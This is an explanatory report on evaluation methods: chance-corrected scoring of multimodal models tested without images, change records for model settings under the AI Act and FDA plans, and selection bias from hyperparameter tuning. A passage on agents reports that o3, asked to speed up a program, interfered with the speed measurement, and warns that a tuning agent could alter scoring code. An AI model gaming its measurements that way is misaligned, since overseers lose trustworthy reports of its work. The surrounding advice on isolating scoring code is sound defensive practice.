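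In another version, the researchers replaced one wrong option with "unknown". Without the image, three of the four models then scored five to nine points higher. A model that rules out "unknown" and guesses among the other four options would get 25% instead of 20%, which could account for much of the gain. Without the image, "unknown" is arguably the best answer, but the scoring counts it as wrong.

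The researchers also combined five of their tests into one robustness score. Oddly, a model loses points in the first test if its accuracy falls when the image is missing, but in the second it loses points if its accuracy stays above chance on questions that require the image. Testers should decide for each set of questions whether accuracy should fall without the image, and report the results separately.

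### How much of the score survives

Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly with the image and 60% without it. Guessing would give 25%.

- Points above chance with the image: 80 − 25 = 55
- Points above chance without it: 60 − 25 = 35
- Share that survives: 35 ÷ 55 ≈ 64%

Dividing 60 by 80 gives 75%, which is too high because both scores include correct guesses. By that method, a model that could only guess without the image would keep 31% of its score (25 ÷ 80), or 63% if the questions were yes-or-no (50 ÷ 80). On the 175 selected questions, GPT-5 keeps 38% of its above-chance score without the image (17.7 ÷ 46.3).

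"Chance" should be the best score a model can get without reading the question. If option C is right 40% of the time, a model that always answers C scores 40%, so the tester should subtract 40 rather than 25. The surviving share is also less precise than it looks. With 200 questions, the 95% interval for a score of 60% is about 53% to 67%. If chance is 25%, the surviving share could therefore be from 51% to 76%, even if the 80% score with the full input were exact.

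The same correction matters for *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which reports that blanking the images lowered one medical model's accuracy on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, from 63% to 51%. The model therefore kept 81% of its accuracy, but if all the questions were yes-or-no, random guessing would score about 50%.

### Descriptions of images that nobody provided

In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro invented a Texas number plate. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described the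 missing images this way 90% to 100% of the time. They did so less often in the companies' ordinary chat interfaces.

The researchers call such a description a "mirage". They also ran four models on six benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This is a simple ratio that doesn't correct for chance. The table applies this correction to the three models and three benchmarks for which the researchers published exact counts. MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) have five answer options per question, and MMMU-Pro (university subjects) has four.

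| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without | Simple ratio | Share above chance that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
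| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

In most rows, models keep a large part of their score without images, but the correction changes the result for Gemini 3 Pro, the best model with images and the worst without them. Asadi and colleagues also state that accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy images added. By their own counts, this is not true for Gemini 3 Pro on either medical benchmark. On MicroVQA, for example, images added 36.7 points to a score of 32.1%.

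To find out how much a model could learn from the text of a benchmark, the researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a set of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the benchmark's text contains clues to the answers. The comparison with radiologists isn't fair, because they hadn't studied 100,000 questions from the same source.

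The wording of the prompt also affected scores. GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without this wording in 23 subjects, lower in five and the same in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model uses hidden patterns only when it acts as if it has an image, though they didn't examine how it works internally. A tester who asks for guesses may therefore underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

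*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 science questions, both with and without their images. Without the images, average accuracy fell from 35.5% to 21.0%, and the gap between the best and worst models narrowed from 38.6 points to 18.5. Much of the difference between the models therefore depended on the images. Only 9.2% of the answers given without images mentioned that necessary visual evidence was missing.

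### Why the model may still have used the image

A high score without the image shows that the model can often do without it. The model may still use the image when it has one. Consider two models that both score 80% with the image and 60% without it:

| Result on each question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 60% | 45% |
| Right only with the image | 20% | 35% |
| Right only without the image | 0% | 15% |
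| Wrong both times | 20% | 5% |

Adding the image changes whether the answer is right on 20% of questions for model A and on 50% for model B. *JMed48k* (2026) presents this breakdown for 20 models on Japanese medical licensing exams. For the proprietary models, adding the image corrected many answers and made few wrong. The models built specially for medicine had a different pattern, and they scored at chance level on questions whose options appeared only inside the image. The researchers conclude that the changes in these models' answers came from the text, not from reading the image. Luck also contributes to such changes, since a model that guesses twice will sometimes be right only the second time.

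A model that answers correctly both with and without the image may still have used the image when it was available. A doctor can suspect a heart attack from a patient's history and then confirm it on the ECG. Without the ECG, the doctor may give the same diagnosis from the history alone. The same problem arises with duplicate features, because a model can use one of them and still answer correctly when it is removed.

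In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the difference inside two open models. They labelled an answer as a likely mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. Simple classifiers could predict this label from the model's internal values while it processed the image. They suggest that some of these answers come from textual clues alone and others from a false internal picture. But the label would also cover an answer from a model that read the image properly and happened to answer the same way without it, in similar words. They leave tests of cause and effect to later work.

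Changing the image so that a different answer becomes correct is more informative than withholding it. Microsoft researchers replaced the original images with ones that supported one of the wrong options. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as a failure to follow the new image. However, the written question still described the original case, so some of the drop may come from the conflict between the text and the image.

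*NepOOC-M* (2026) trained models to detect captions that misrepresent a photograph, and several of its tests together make a convincing case that one model ignored the images. The paper's best-known combination of image and text networks scored about 94.6 out of 100, and the text network alone scored about 94.7. Swapping the test images or making them black changed at most one of 228 predictions in any training run.

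The distinction also applies to text. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that success with part of the input shows that a clue exists, but not that models use it. In that study, models looked for the error in a record of an AI agent's work. The researchers moved one clue without moving the error, so any change in a model's answer had to come from moving the clue.

### Blank images, wrong images and refusals

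The result depends on what replaces the image. Removing the image entirely shows how well the model does from text alone, but the model may detect the missing input. A blank image keeps the format the same but is also an unusual input. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026), black or white images mostly gave little improvement over text alone and sometimes lowered accuracy. A real image from another question looks normal, but it may support a wrong answer.

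*Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) compares three conditions on yes-or-no medical questions: no image, a black image and a randomly chosen medical image. The models' average confidence was about 0.79 in the first two conditions and 0.90 with the random image. The condition also affected how often the models answered "yes", which can raise or lower accuracy depending on how many of the benchmark's correct answers are "yes". In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), several models answered "no" to practically every question when they had no image. They scored 50% because half of the correct answers were "no".

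Refusals to answer make the results harder to compare. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, gave four models 60 questions from Italian medical exams, ten times each, and replaced the images with blank ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 55.3%, while the other three models lost 2.4 to 8.5 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4o relied most on the images, but they also report that its accuracy fell so far largely because it refused to answer. The drop therefore reflects GPT-4o's refusals more than its use of images.

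Testers should report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Suppose a model tested without the images answers 70 of 100 questions, gets 55 right and declines the other 30. Its accuracy is 55% if refusals count as errors and 79% among the questions it answered. Running the test again with an instruction to choose an option shows how much the model can infer from the text. The run that allows refusals matters more for a lender whose system reads photographed payslips, because the system should ask for a photograph again if it fails to upload, rather than invent an income.

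Ordinary training does little to teach a model how to respond when the image is missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that if every training example includes the right image, the model's response to a missing one has no effect on its training loss. Adding more such examples doesn't help, so developers have to include cases with missing or mismatched images.

The two runs should also use the same model and the same kind of replacement. In *HumanVQA* (2026), accuracy was 49% to 60% without images and 57% to 94% with them, but some models received a grey image in place of the original and others received only text. One Gemini model was no longer available to the researchers, so they used a newer version for the run without images. The difference between the two Gemini scores therefore reflects both the loss of the image and the change of version.

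### Questions that don't need the image

Some questions that come with an image can be answered well from the text alone. One of the Italian exam questions describes a rough brown lesion with clear margins and gives details of its surface, and GPT-4o correctly identified a harmless skin growth without the photograph, as a doctor might. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks for the Microsoft study judged that the text was enough for most of the *JAMA* questions, which fits the small drops in the first column of the table.

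Testing people on the same inputs helps show how much the images should matter. In *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about groups of people, accuracy fell by 1.9% for GPT-4o and by 4.0% for people when they had only transcripts and other text. The researchers conclude that people made more use of the images. But people's accuracy also fell only slightly, so most of the questions evidently didn't require the images. A high text-only score is a fault in a benchmark presented as a test of vision, but may be harmless in one that measures medical knowledge.

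Benchmark makers who want to measure vision usually filter out questions that models can answer from text. MMStar excludes questions that language models answered correctly without the image, and the rest were then reviewed by hand. MMMU-Pro also started by removing such questions from an older benchmark, yet the models in the table above still scored 45% to 50% on MMMU-Pro without images. A filter based on one generation of models may not work for the next.

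Asadi and colleagues propose filtering again for each comparison, by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks. Many of the removed questions may have required the image, because a model can guess correctly. If three models guess independently on a question with five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so the filter would remove about half of the questions that require the image. Running each model several times with the options in a new order, and removing only the questions it always gets right, would reduce this problem. With four options, a model that guesses has a 1 in 64 chance of being right in all of three runs.

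The filter also makes the remaining questions unusually hard. A model that always gave its text-only answer would score zero on them, because the filter keeps only questions where that answer was wrong. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing, perhaps because it often repeated its text-only answer. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as absolute measures. They also found that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but the models that changed places were only one or two points apart after filtering, so the changes could be due to chance.

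Brown and colleagues run five-fold cross-validation on the test questions with a text-only model to look for clues that a model could learn from the benchmark itself. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video, training raised the text-only score by 17.9 points. It made almost no difference on MMMU, the benchmark from which MMMU-Pro derives, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images. GPT-4o's success there therefore probably came from knowledge it already had, not from patterns in the test.

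Brown and colleagues then removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench, using handwritten rules to find the most predictable ones. For a model trained on similar questions, accuracy fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without the video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with it. The gap between the two grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, which shows that the choice of questions mattered, not just the smaller size of the test. But the filter also changed what the benchmark covers. It removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones, so they released the result as a separate benchmark rather than a replacement.

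## Recording changes to hyperparameters and other settings

Comparing a model's scores with and without added noise or removed features is fair only if nothing else changed between the two runs. The HumanVQA researchers reported switching to a newer Gemini model between runs, so readers can allow for the switch. A change record lists such changes for every setting not learned from the training data.

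### What counts as a change

A record should cover at least the settings in this table. The last five apply to language models.

| Setting | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.10 to 0.05 |
| Model size | 300 trees to 500 |
| Regularisation (a penalty on complexity) | Doubling the penalty |
| Stopping point of training | After 50 rounds without improvement to after 20 |
| Decision threshold, such as the lender's refusal cutoff | 0.50 to 0.35 |
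| Data cleaning rules | Deleting incomes above £1 million instead of checking them |
| Random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) | 1 to 7 |
| Numerical precision | 32 bits per number to 8 |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | Adding "If the payslip is unreadable, ask for another photograph" |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 to 0 |
| Reasoning budget (how much working the model may write before it answers) | 4,000 word pieces to 16,000 |
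| Tools | Adding a calculator or web search |
| Surrounding software | Letting the model try again after a failed check |

The software around a model can change a score as much as a new model can. Suppose a language model gets 70% of sums right, and a developer adds a program that checks each answer and allows up to three tries. If the check is perfect and the tries are independent, the system gets 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, of sums right with the same model.

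*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, also lists changes to safeguards, such as input and output filters, and to how people oversee the system. If the lender stops having staff review refusals, more of the model's errors will reach applicants, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

The type of change determines which tests the lender has to repeat. If the lender changes the learning rate, model size, penalty, stopping point, seed or a cleaning rule for the training data, it has to retrain the model and repeat every noise and removal test. If it changes only the decision threshold, it has to repeat the tests that use accuracy or changed decisions, but not those that use AUC. Lowering the precision rounds the numbers inside the finished model, which can alter any output. A new prompt, temperature, reasoning budget or tool can also alter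 any output, so the lender should repeat all the tests after any of these changes.

### One complete entry

Someone else should be able to repeat or undo a change from the entry alone. *3.4.2.3 Evaluation*, part of the non-profit Partnership on AI's guide to documentation, lists decision thresholds among the things to document. For updates, it recommends recording what triggered the change, the reason for it, who is responsible for maintenance and whether the old version is still available.

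Suppose the lender has a second model, which predicts which existing borrowers will miss a payment in the next three months. Staff call the borrowers whose predicted probability is above a threshold and offer them help. An analyst lowers that threshold after looking at validation data:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Early-warning model 2.4, replacing 2.3 |
| Date | 12 October 2026 |
| Person or program | R.O., credit analyst. Approved by K.L., model risk, on 14 October |
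| Setting | Decision threshold |
| Old and new value | 0.50 → 0.35 |
| Reason | Version 2.3 missed 40 of the 100 borrowers who went on to miss a payment. Staff have time to call 10% of borrowers, and it flagged only 4.5% |
| Data consulted | Validation file 7, with 2,000 borrowers from January to March 2026. No test data |
| Scores before | 60 of 100 found, 30 unnecessary calls, accuracy 96.5%, AUC 0.91 |
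| Scores after | 80 of 100 found, 80 unnecessary calls, accuracy 95.0%, AUC 0.91 |
| Failed trials | 0.45: 67 found, 39 unnecessary calls. 0.40: 74 found, 52 unnecessary calls. 0.30: 83 found, 177 unnecessary calls, over the limit for calls. Retraining with extra weight on missed payments: AUC 0.90, abandoned |
| Tests to rerun | Noise and removal tests that use accuracy or changed decisions, results for each group of borrowers, final test |
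| How to undo | Set the threshold to 0.50. Version 2.3 is in the archive |

Accuracy fell by 1.5 points, so a reviewer who saw only that figure might think the change was a mistake. The reason and the number of borrowers found explain why the analyst made it. The "after" scores come from the same borrowers the analyst used to choose the threshold, so they may slightly overstate the model's performance. The lender still needs a final test on other data.

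The failed trials also show why the noise test needs repeating at the new threshold of 0.35. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.45 would add 16 borrowers to the call list, whereas lowering it from 0.35 to 0.30 would add 100. Many more borrowers therefore score just below 0.35 than just below 0.50. Small errors in their data could move them across the threshold, so a pass at 0.50 is a poor guide to how many decisions would change at 0.35.

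### What tracking tools save

Software can fill in much of such an entry. Experiment trackers, such as MLflow and Weights & Biases, save information each time a developer trains or tests a model. A typical setup works like this:

1. When a run starts, the tracker gives it a number and saves the time and the user's name.
2. It saves the identifier of the current code from Git, a program that keeps every saved version of a set of files.
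3. A data versioning tool calculates a fingerprint of each data file, a short code that changes if even one income in the file changes.
4. The tracker copies the settings, the seed and the versions of the software libraries.
5. When the run ends, it stores the scores and the trained model under the same run number.

Comparing two runs then gives the old and new values and both sets of scores. But if a developer edits the code without saving the edit in Git, the identifier points to code that did not produce the model, so the lender should block runs with unsaved edits. A fingerprint shows that a file has changed but can't restore the old one, so the lender has to keep a copy of each version.

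Trackers also don't record what people do outside them. An analyst might open a chart of test results, notice that the model does badly on self-employed borrowers and add a feature the next day. The tracker saves the new feature but not the fact that the analyst had looked at the test results first. It also misses a threshold that someone changes in a spreadsheet or on a vendor's settings page. Developers often try ideas on their own computers without the tracker, and may delete runs that went badly, which hides the number of attempts.

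Some of these gaps are easy to narrow. The tracker can save each run when it starts rather than when it finishes, so that crashed and cancelled runs stay on file. If it numbers runs in order and the log jumps from 118 to 131, a reviewer can ask about the 12 missing runs. The lender can keep the test data on a server that logs every request to open it. The server can't log a colleague mentioning last week's test results, so the lender has to ask analysts to write down anything they learn that way.

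### Changes made by programs and vendors

A program often chooses the settings. A search over four tree depths, five learning rates and three penalties tries 60 combinations, and with five-fold cross-validation it trains 300 models. The lender can record the search as one entry, with the person who launched it and the program's version in the "person or program" field. The entry also needs the range of each setting, the rule for choosing the next trial, the metric, the data, the seed and the scores from all 60 combinations. If the analyst looks at the results and runs a second search over a narrower range, that search gets its own entry.

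Many search programs stop weak trials early to save time, but a low learning rate may look poor after 10 rounds of training and turn out best after 500. The log should show when each trial stopped, because an early score isn't comparable with one from a complete run.

An AI agent with permission to edit files can change much more than a search program can, including the cleaning rules, the choice of metric and the code that calculates the score. In June 2025, the evaluation group METR described cases in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to make a program faster and instead interfered with the measurement of its speed. An agent tuning a model could similarly raise the score by altering the scoring code. The lender should keep the scoring code and the test data where the agent can't edit them.

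The software that runs the agent, not the agent itself, should write the log. It should save every file the agent changed, every command it ran, and the agent's model version and instructions. The agent can also give a reason for each change, but even a fluent explanation may not describe the actual cause, so a reviewer should compare it with the edits and the scores.

Vendors can change a system without any action by its user. Schnurr describes a recruitment system whose vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one, which significantly alters the system's accuracy. Companies also test updates by sending randomly selected users to the new version. A lender that buys a language model should save the version name with each answer and run the same fixed set of cases every day, since a sudden change in the answers would reveal an unannounced update.

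The buyer may still lack the information it needs for its record. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a recruitment system that uses another company's language model without further training. The system's developer can therefore adjust only settings outside training. The researchers warn that such developers struggle to get the technical details they need to show that they comply with the AI Act.

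A change to one system can also affect another. In an example from Schnurr, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to raise an alarm if a patient deteriorates afterwards. The second system sets its alarm threshold according to the first system's estimate. A routine update that makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients could therefore make the alarms less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm system. An entry should name the other systems that use the model's output, so that their owners know to test them again.

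### What the AI Act requires

Providers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must contain. Several items concern settings and changes:

- the system's version and its relation to earlier versions
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- what the system is designed to optimise
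- the methods for cleaning data
- changes that the provider has planned in advance
- test logs and reports, with dates and the signatures of the people responsible
- relevant changes that the provider makes during the system's life

The annex doesn't mention learning rates, seeds or abandoned runs. It requires "the relevance of the different parameters", where "parameters" could mean either the values learned in training or the ones people choose. It doesn't define a "relevant" change, so a provider could comply with a much less detailed record than the entry above. The *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency, has a separate section on tracking changes.

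After a substantial modification, the provider has to carry out a new conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out this rule, in the version that applied before the amendments of July 2026. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after launch that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

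It is not clear whether moving a threshold is a substantial modification. Schnurr considers a personnel department that uses a vendor's settings page to lower the score a candidate needs for the shortlist. The code and the training data stay the same, but the risks may change. Schnurr does not settle the case, but argues that the answer depends largely on what was anticipated in the first assessment. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

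If a lender expects to adjust its refusal cutoff, its first assessment should include the permitted range and the tests for each change. Article 43 explicitly exempts planned changes only for systems that continue to learn after launch, but the definition of a substantial modification excludes any change the provider planned in the first assessment. A very broad plan would make later changes easier, but the provider would have to show that the system meets the requirements across the whole range.

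If a new assessment is necessary, the lender may not have to repeat every test. Schnurr cites the EU's general guidance on product rules, under which companies needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. For the early-warning model, the lender could therefore avoid repeating the noise tests that use AUC. It would need a reliable record to show that the threshold was the only thing that changed.

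The date of a change can also determine whether the duties apply. According to Modulos, a vendor of AI governance software, high-risk systems that were on the market before the new application dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. (Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A lender that launches its loan model before 2 December 2027 and relies on this exemption would need to show what it has changed since.

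### Changes approved in advance

US makers of medical devices can ask the FDA to approve some changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers these plans. According to the Federal Register notice (2024) of an earlier version of that guidance, a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device.

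Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the company can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. Jha adds in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* that a plan is only for changes that would otherwise require a new application, and that changes outside the plan still need the FDA's review.

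Suppose a hospital alarm has a threshold of 0.50. Its plan might allow any threshold from 0.30 to 0.50 if, in a test on 2,000 new patients, the alarm flags at least 75% of those who deteriorate and no more than 10% of all patients. The plan would also describe the harm from missed patients and false alarms. The company could lower the threshold to 0.35 if the alarm passed that test, but the plan would not allow 0.25, however good the results.

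The lender could adopt the same practice voluntarily. In an ordinary change record, people explain a choice after making it, when it is easy to find a reason that fits the result. A plan sets the permitted range and the pass mark beforehand, but it can't cover problems nobody expected, so the lender would still need the ordinary record.

### What a record proves

A complete record shows what people did, in what order and with which data. A reviewer can check it by picking an entry, rebuilding the model from the saved code, data and settings, and comparing its scores with the recorded ones. If the rebuilt early-warning model finds 71 borrowers instead of 80, something is missing from the record.

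Scores from repeated runs may not match to the last digit. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, even with the same seed, and these differences can grow over millions of training steps. The record should specify how close a repeated score has to be, for example an AUC within 0.002.

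A successful repeat doesn't show that the change was good. If the scoring code counts some borrowers twice, the repeat will produce the same wrong score. The entry for the early-warning model could also be accurate in every field and still describe a poor decision. Perhaps borrowers missed more payments than usual from January to March because of heating bills, or perhaps the calls don't help anyone. To find out, the lender would need to look at data from other months and compare borrowers who got a call with similar borrowers who didn't.

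A record is also weaker evidence if the people whose work it documents can rewrite it. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping each version of the documentation unchanged and making corrections in a new version.

### The complaint about workload

TechOps is a set of free templates for the AI Act's technical documentation, with one each for data, models and applications. Each team documents only its own work and refers to the other templates for the rest. The model template has space for hyperparameter tuning, regularisation and early stopping. Among similar proposals, *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) has four cards, for the use case, the data, the model and its operation. The cards are organised by stage of development because developers find that order easier to follow than the order by type of risk in an existing catalogue.

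Lucaj and colleagues interviewed 15 people about their templates. Most were researchers and developers in industry, and two were legal researchers. Seven worried that templates for the whole life of a system would overwhelm someone who works on one part of it. Eight raised the problem of entering the same information twice. Two didn't see why they should document hyperparameters at all.

The researchers told the two people who questioned hyperparameters that these settings help to show how biased a model may be. That claim is too strong if it means the settings alone, since a reviewer can't judge bias from a tree depth of six without scores for each group. Their example about loans is more convincing. If developers choose settings only to maximise AUC, the model may approve fewer people from marginalised groups whose profiles resemble those of past rejected applicants. A reviewer can spot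 this risk if the record names the metric developers used to choose the settings.

The researchers mainly address the complaint about workload through automation. Their interviews suggested that developers will mostly log what their tools generate while they code. The TechOps templates are therefore text files that a team can keep in Git next to its code, where anyone can see who edited which part. To reduce duplication, the application template uses colour to mark information that should come from the other two templates. But the researchers concede that such thorough documentation takes a lot of time and may be hard to keep up.

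The European Commission's *Article 11* lets small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps, the next size up, provide the Annex IV information using a simplified form. The Commission must create this form, and the outside bodies that assess some systems must accept it. Partnership on AI argues that planning and documenting updates also helps developers, because it makes them schedule the work and may encourage caution. It acknowledges that a published timetable can become a liability if the team misses a deadline. It suggests tying updates to a measured trigger instead, such as a fall in performance.

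Some interviewees also feared giving away trade secrets. Lucaj and colleagues showed them how to describe a model without disclosing its fine-tuning or optimisation methods. Leaving these out may be acceptable in a document for customers, but a reviewer needs them to repeat a change. The lender can keep a full record internally and give outsiders a shorter version that lists what was omitted.

The interviews help identify what annoys people about documentation, but they didn't measure how many hours the templates take or whether teams that use them catch more mistakes. The lender can limit the work by writing full entries only for changes that reach a released model or that are made after someone looks at data outside the training set, and leaving the rest to the tracker. If a month's work produces 300 automatic logs and four changes that need full entries, writing those entries at 15 minutes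 each takes an hour.

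## How tuning inflates a score and what the record can correct

The list of failed trials in a change record also helps a reviewer judge how much of a model's score is luck. Any score from a limited number of cases is partly luck, and a developer who tries many settings and keeps the highest-scoring one tends to keep one whose score was lucky. This selection bias inflates the score even when everyone is honest and the scoring code is correct.

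### The best of 20 equal settings

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% and a developer scores it on 900 validation cases. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 900) = 0.01, or 1 percentage point, so the measured accuracy will be between 89% and 91% about two thirds of the time.

Suppose the developer tries 20 settings, all with a true accuracy of 90%. If the chance errors in the 20 scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest score will be on average 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy, at about 91.9%. The developer would report a gain of almost 2 points, but the chosen model would still score about 90% on new cases.

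The excess is usually smaller in practice, because the developer scores all the settings on the same cases. If those cases happen to include many hard ones, all 20 scores fall together. Only the part of the error that differs between settings affects which one is chosen. If, for any two settings, one is right and the other wrong on 4% of cases, the chance errors in their scores have a correlation of about 0.78. This multiplies the expected excess by √(1 − 0.78), reducing it to about 0.9 points.

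| Settings tried | Expected excess, independent errors | Expected excess, correlation of 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 1.2 points |

More cases also reduce the bias. On 10,000 cases the standard error is 0.3 points, so even with independent errors the best of 20 settings would score only about 0.6 points too high. Selection bias is largest when the settings are about equally accurate. If one of the 20 had a true accuracy of 95%, it would be chosen nearly every time and its score would have almost no bias.

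### Two measurements of the bias

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the excess under conditions common in cancer research, with few patients and thousands of genes. For each experiment, they generated at least 1,000 artificial data sets, each with 40 samples split evenly between two classes and 6,000 gene measurements per sample. The measurements had the same distribution in both classes, so every classifier had a true error of 50%.

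The researchers tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and kept the settings with the lowest error. Shrunken centroids, which assigns a sample to the class with the nearest average profile, had one setting to tune. A support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest margin between classes, had two. The researchers then tested each tuned classifier on 20,000 new samples.

| Classifier | Average error reported after tuning | Average true error | Data sets where the reported error was over 20 points too low |
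|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
| Support vector machine | 41.7% | 50.0% | 25.3% |

For the support vector machine, the researchers selected the genes again in every round of cross-validation, so its bias came from tuning two numbers, not from selecting genes before testing.

The bias is smaller on real data with more cases, but it can still determine which method scores best. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) used 13 benchmark data sets to compare two ways of estimating the error of a classifier with two settings. One was to tune the settings once on all the data, then run ten-fold cross-validation with those settings fixed. The other was to retune in each round without the cases held back for that round. Tuning on all the data gave a lower error on all 13 data sets. The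 gap ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, with the largest on a breast-cancer data set, where the error was 26.28% after tuning on all the data and 27.47% after retuning in each round.

Cawley and Talbot also compared three similar classifiers, tuning each one separately for every split of the data, and found no significant difference between them. They then evaluated one of the three with a more lenient procedure used in many earlier papers, which was to tune the settings on the first five splits and apply the median of each setting to every split. That classifier now appeared significantly better than the other two. A reader who compares error rates from different papers can unknowingly make the same unfair comparison.

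### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation removes most of the bias by repeating the tuning inside every round of testing. With 20 settings and five parts, the steps are:

1. Divide the data into five parts and set the first part aside.
2. Run five-fold cross-validation for all 20 settings on the other four parts, and choose the best setting.
3. Train a model with that setting on all four parts, and score it on the part set aside.
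4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with each of the other parts set aside in turn.
5. Average the five scores. This is the estimate to report.
6. Run the same tuning once on all the data to get the final model.

Each round of testing trains 20 × 5 + 1 = 101 models, so the five rounds in the estimate train 505, and producing the final model takes another 101. Any other choice that depends on the data, such as which features to keep, also belongs in step 2.

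As with feature selection, the average describes the whole procedure rather than any one setting. A developer who copied the setting from the highest-scoring round would reintroduce the selection bias.

When Varma and Simon used nested cross-validation, the average error estimate was 54.2% on data with nothing to learn, where the true error was 50%. On data where ten genes differed between the classes, it was 35.3%, compared with a true error of 32.0%. They attribute the slight overestimates to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That can't explain the 54.2%, because when there is nothing to learn, the true error is 50% with any number of samples. A more likely cause is that removing one sample leaves its class with 19 samples and the other with 20, which biases the classifier towards the other class.

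*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the idea, which is older than its name, to the statistician Stone, who distinguished between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess one. Not every developer needs it. Our lender can instead tune on its validation loans and score the chosen model once on 10,000 untouched test loans. According to *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, the bias may also be negligible when a developer compares only a few stable models.

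### When tuning makes the model worse

Tuning can produce a worse model as well as a misleading score. Cawley and Talbot tuned several settings of a classifier on 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 cases each. On average, the cross-validation error kept falling as tuning continued, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) examines how common this is, using published records of tuning runs from seven earlier studies. For each run, it calculates the share of the gain from tuning that was later lost. Suppose a model's AUC on new data rises from 0.78 with the first setting to 0.80, then falls to 0.79 when the search switches to another setting with a better validation score. The run has lost half its gain, so its value is 0.5. A value above 1 means that the chosen setting performs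 worse on new data than the first one.

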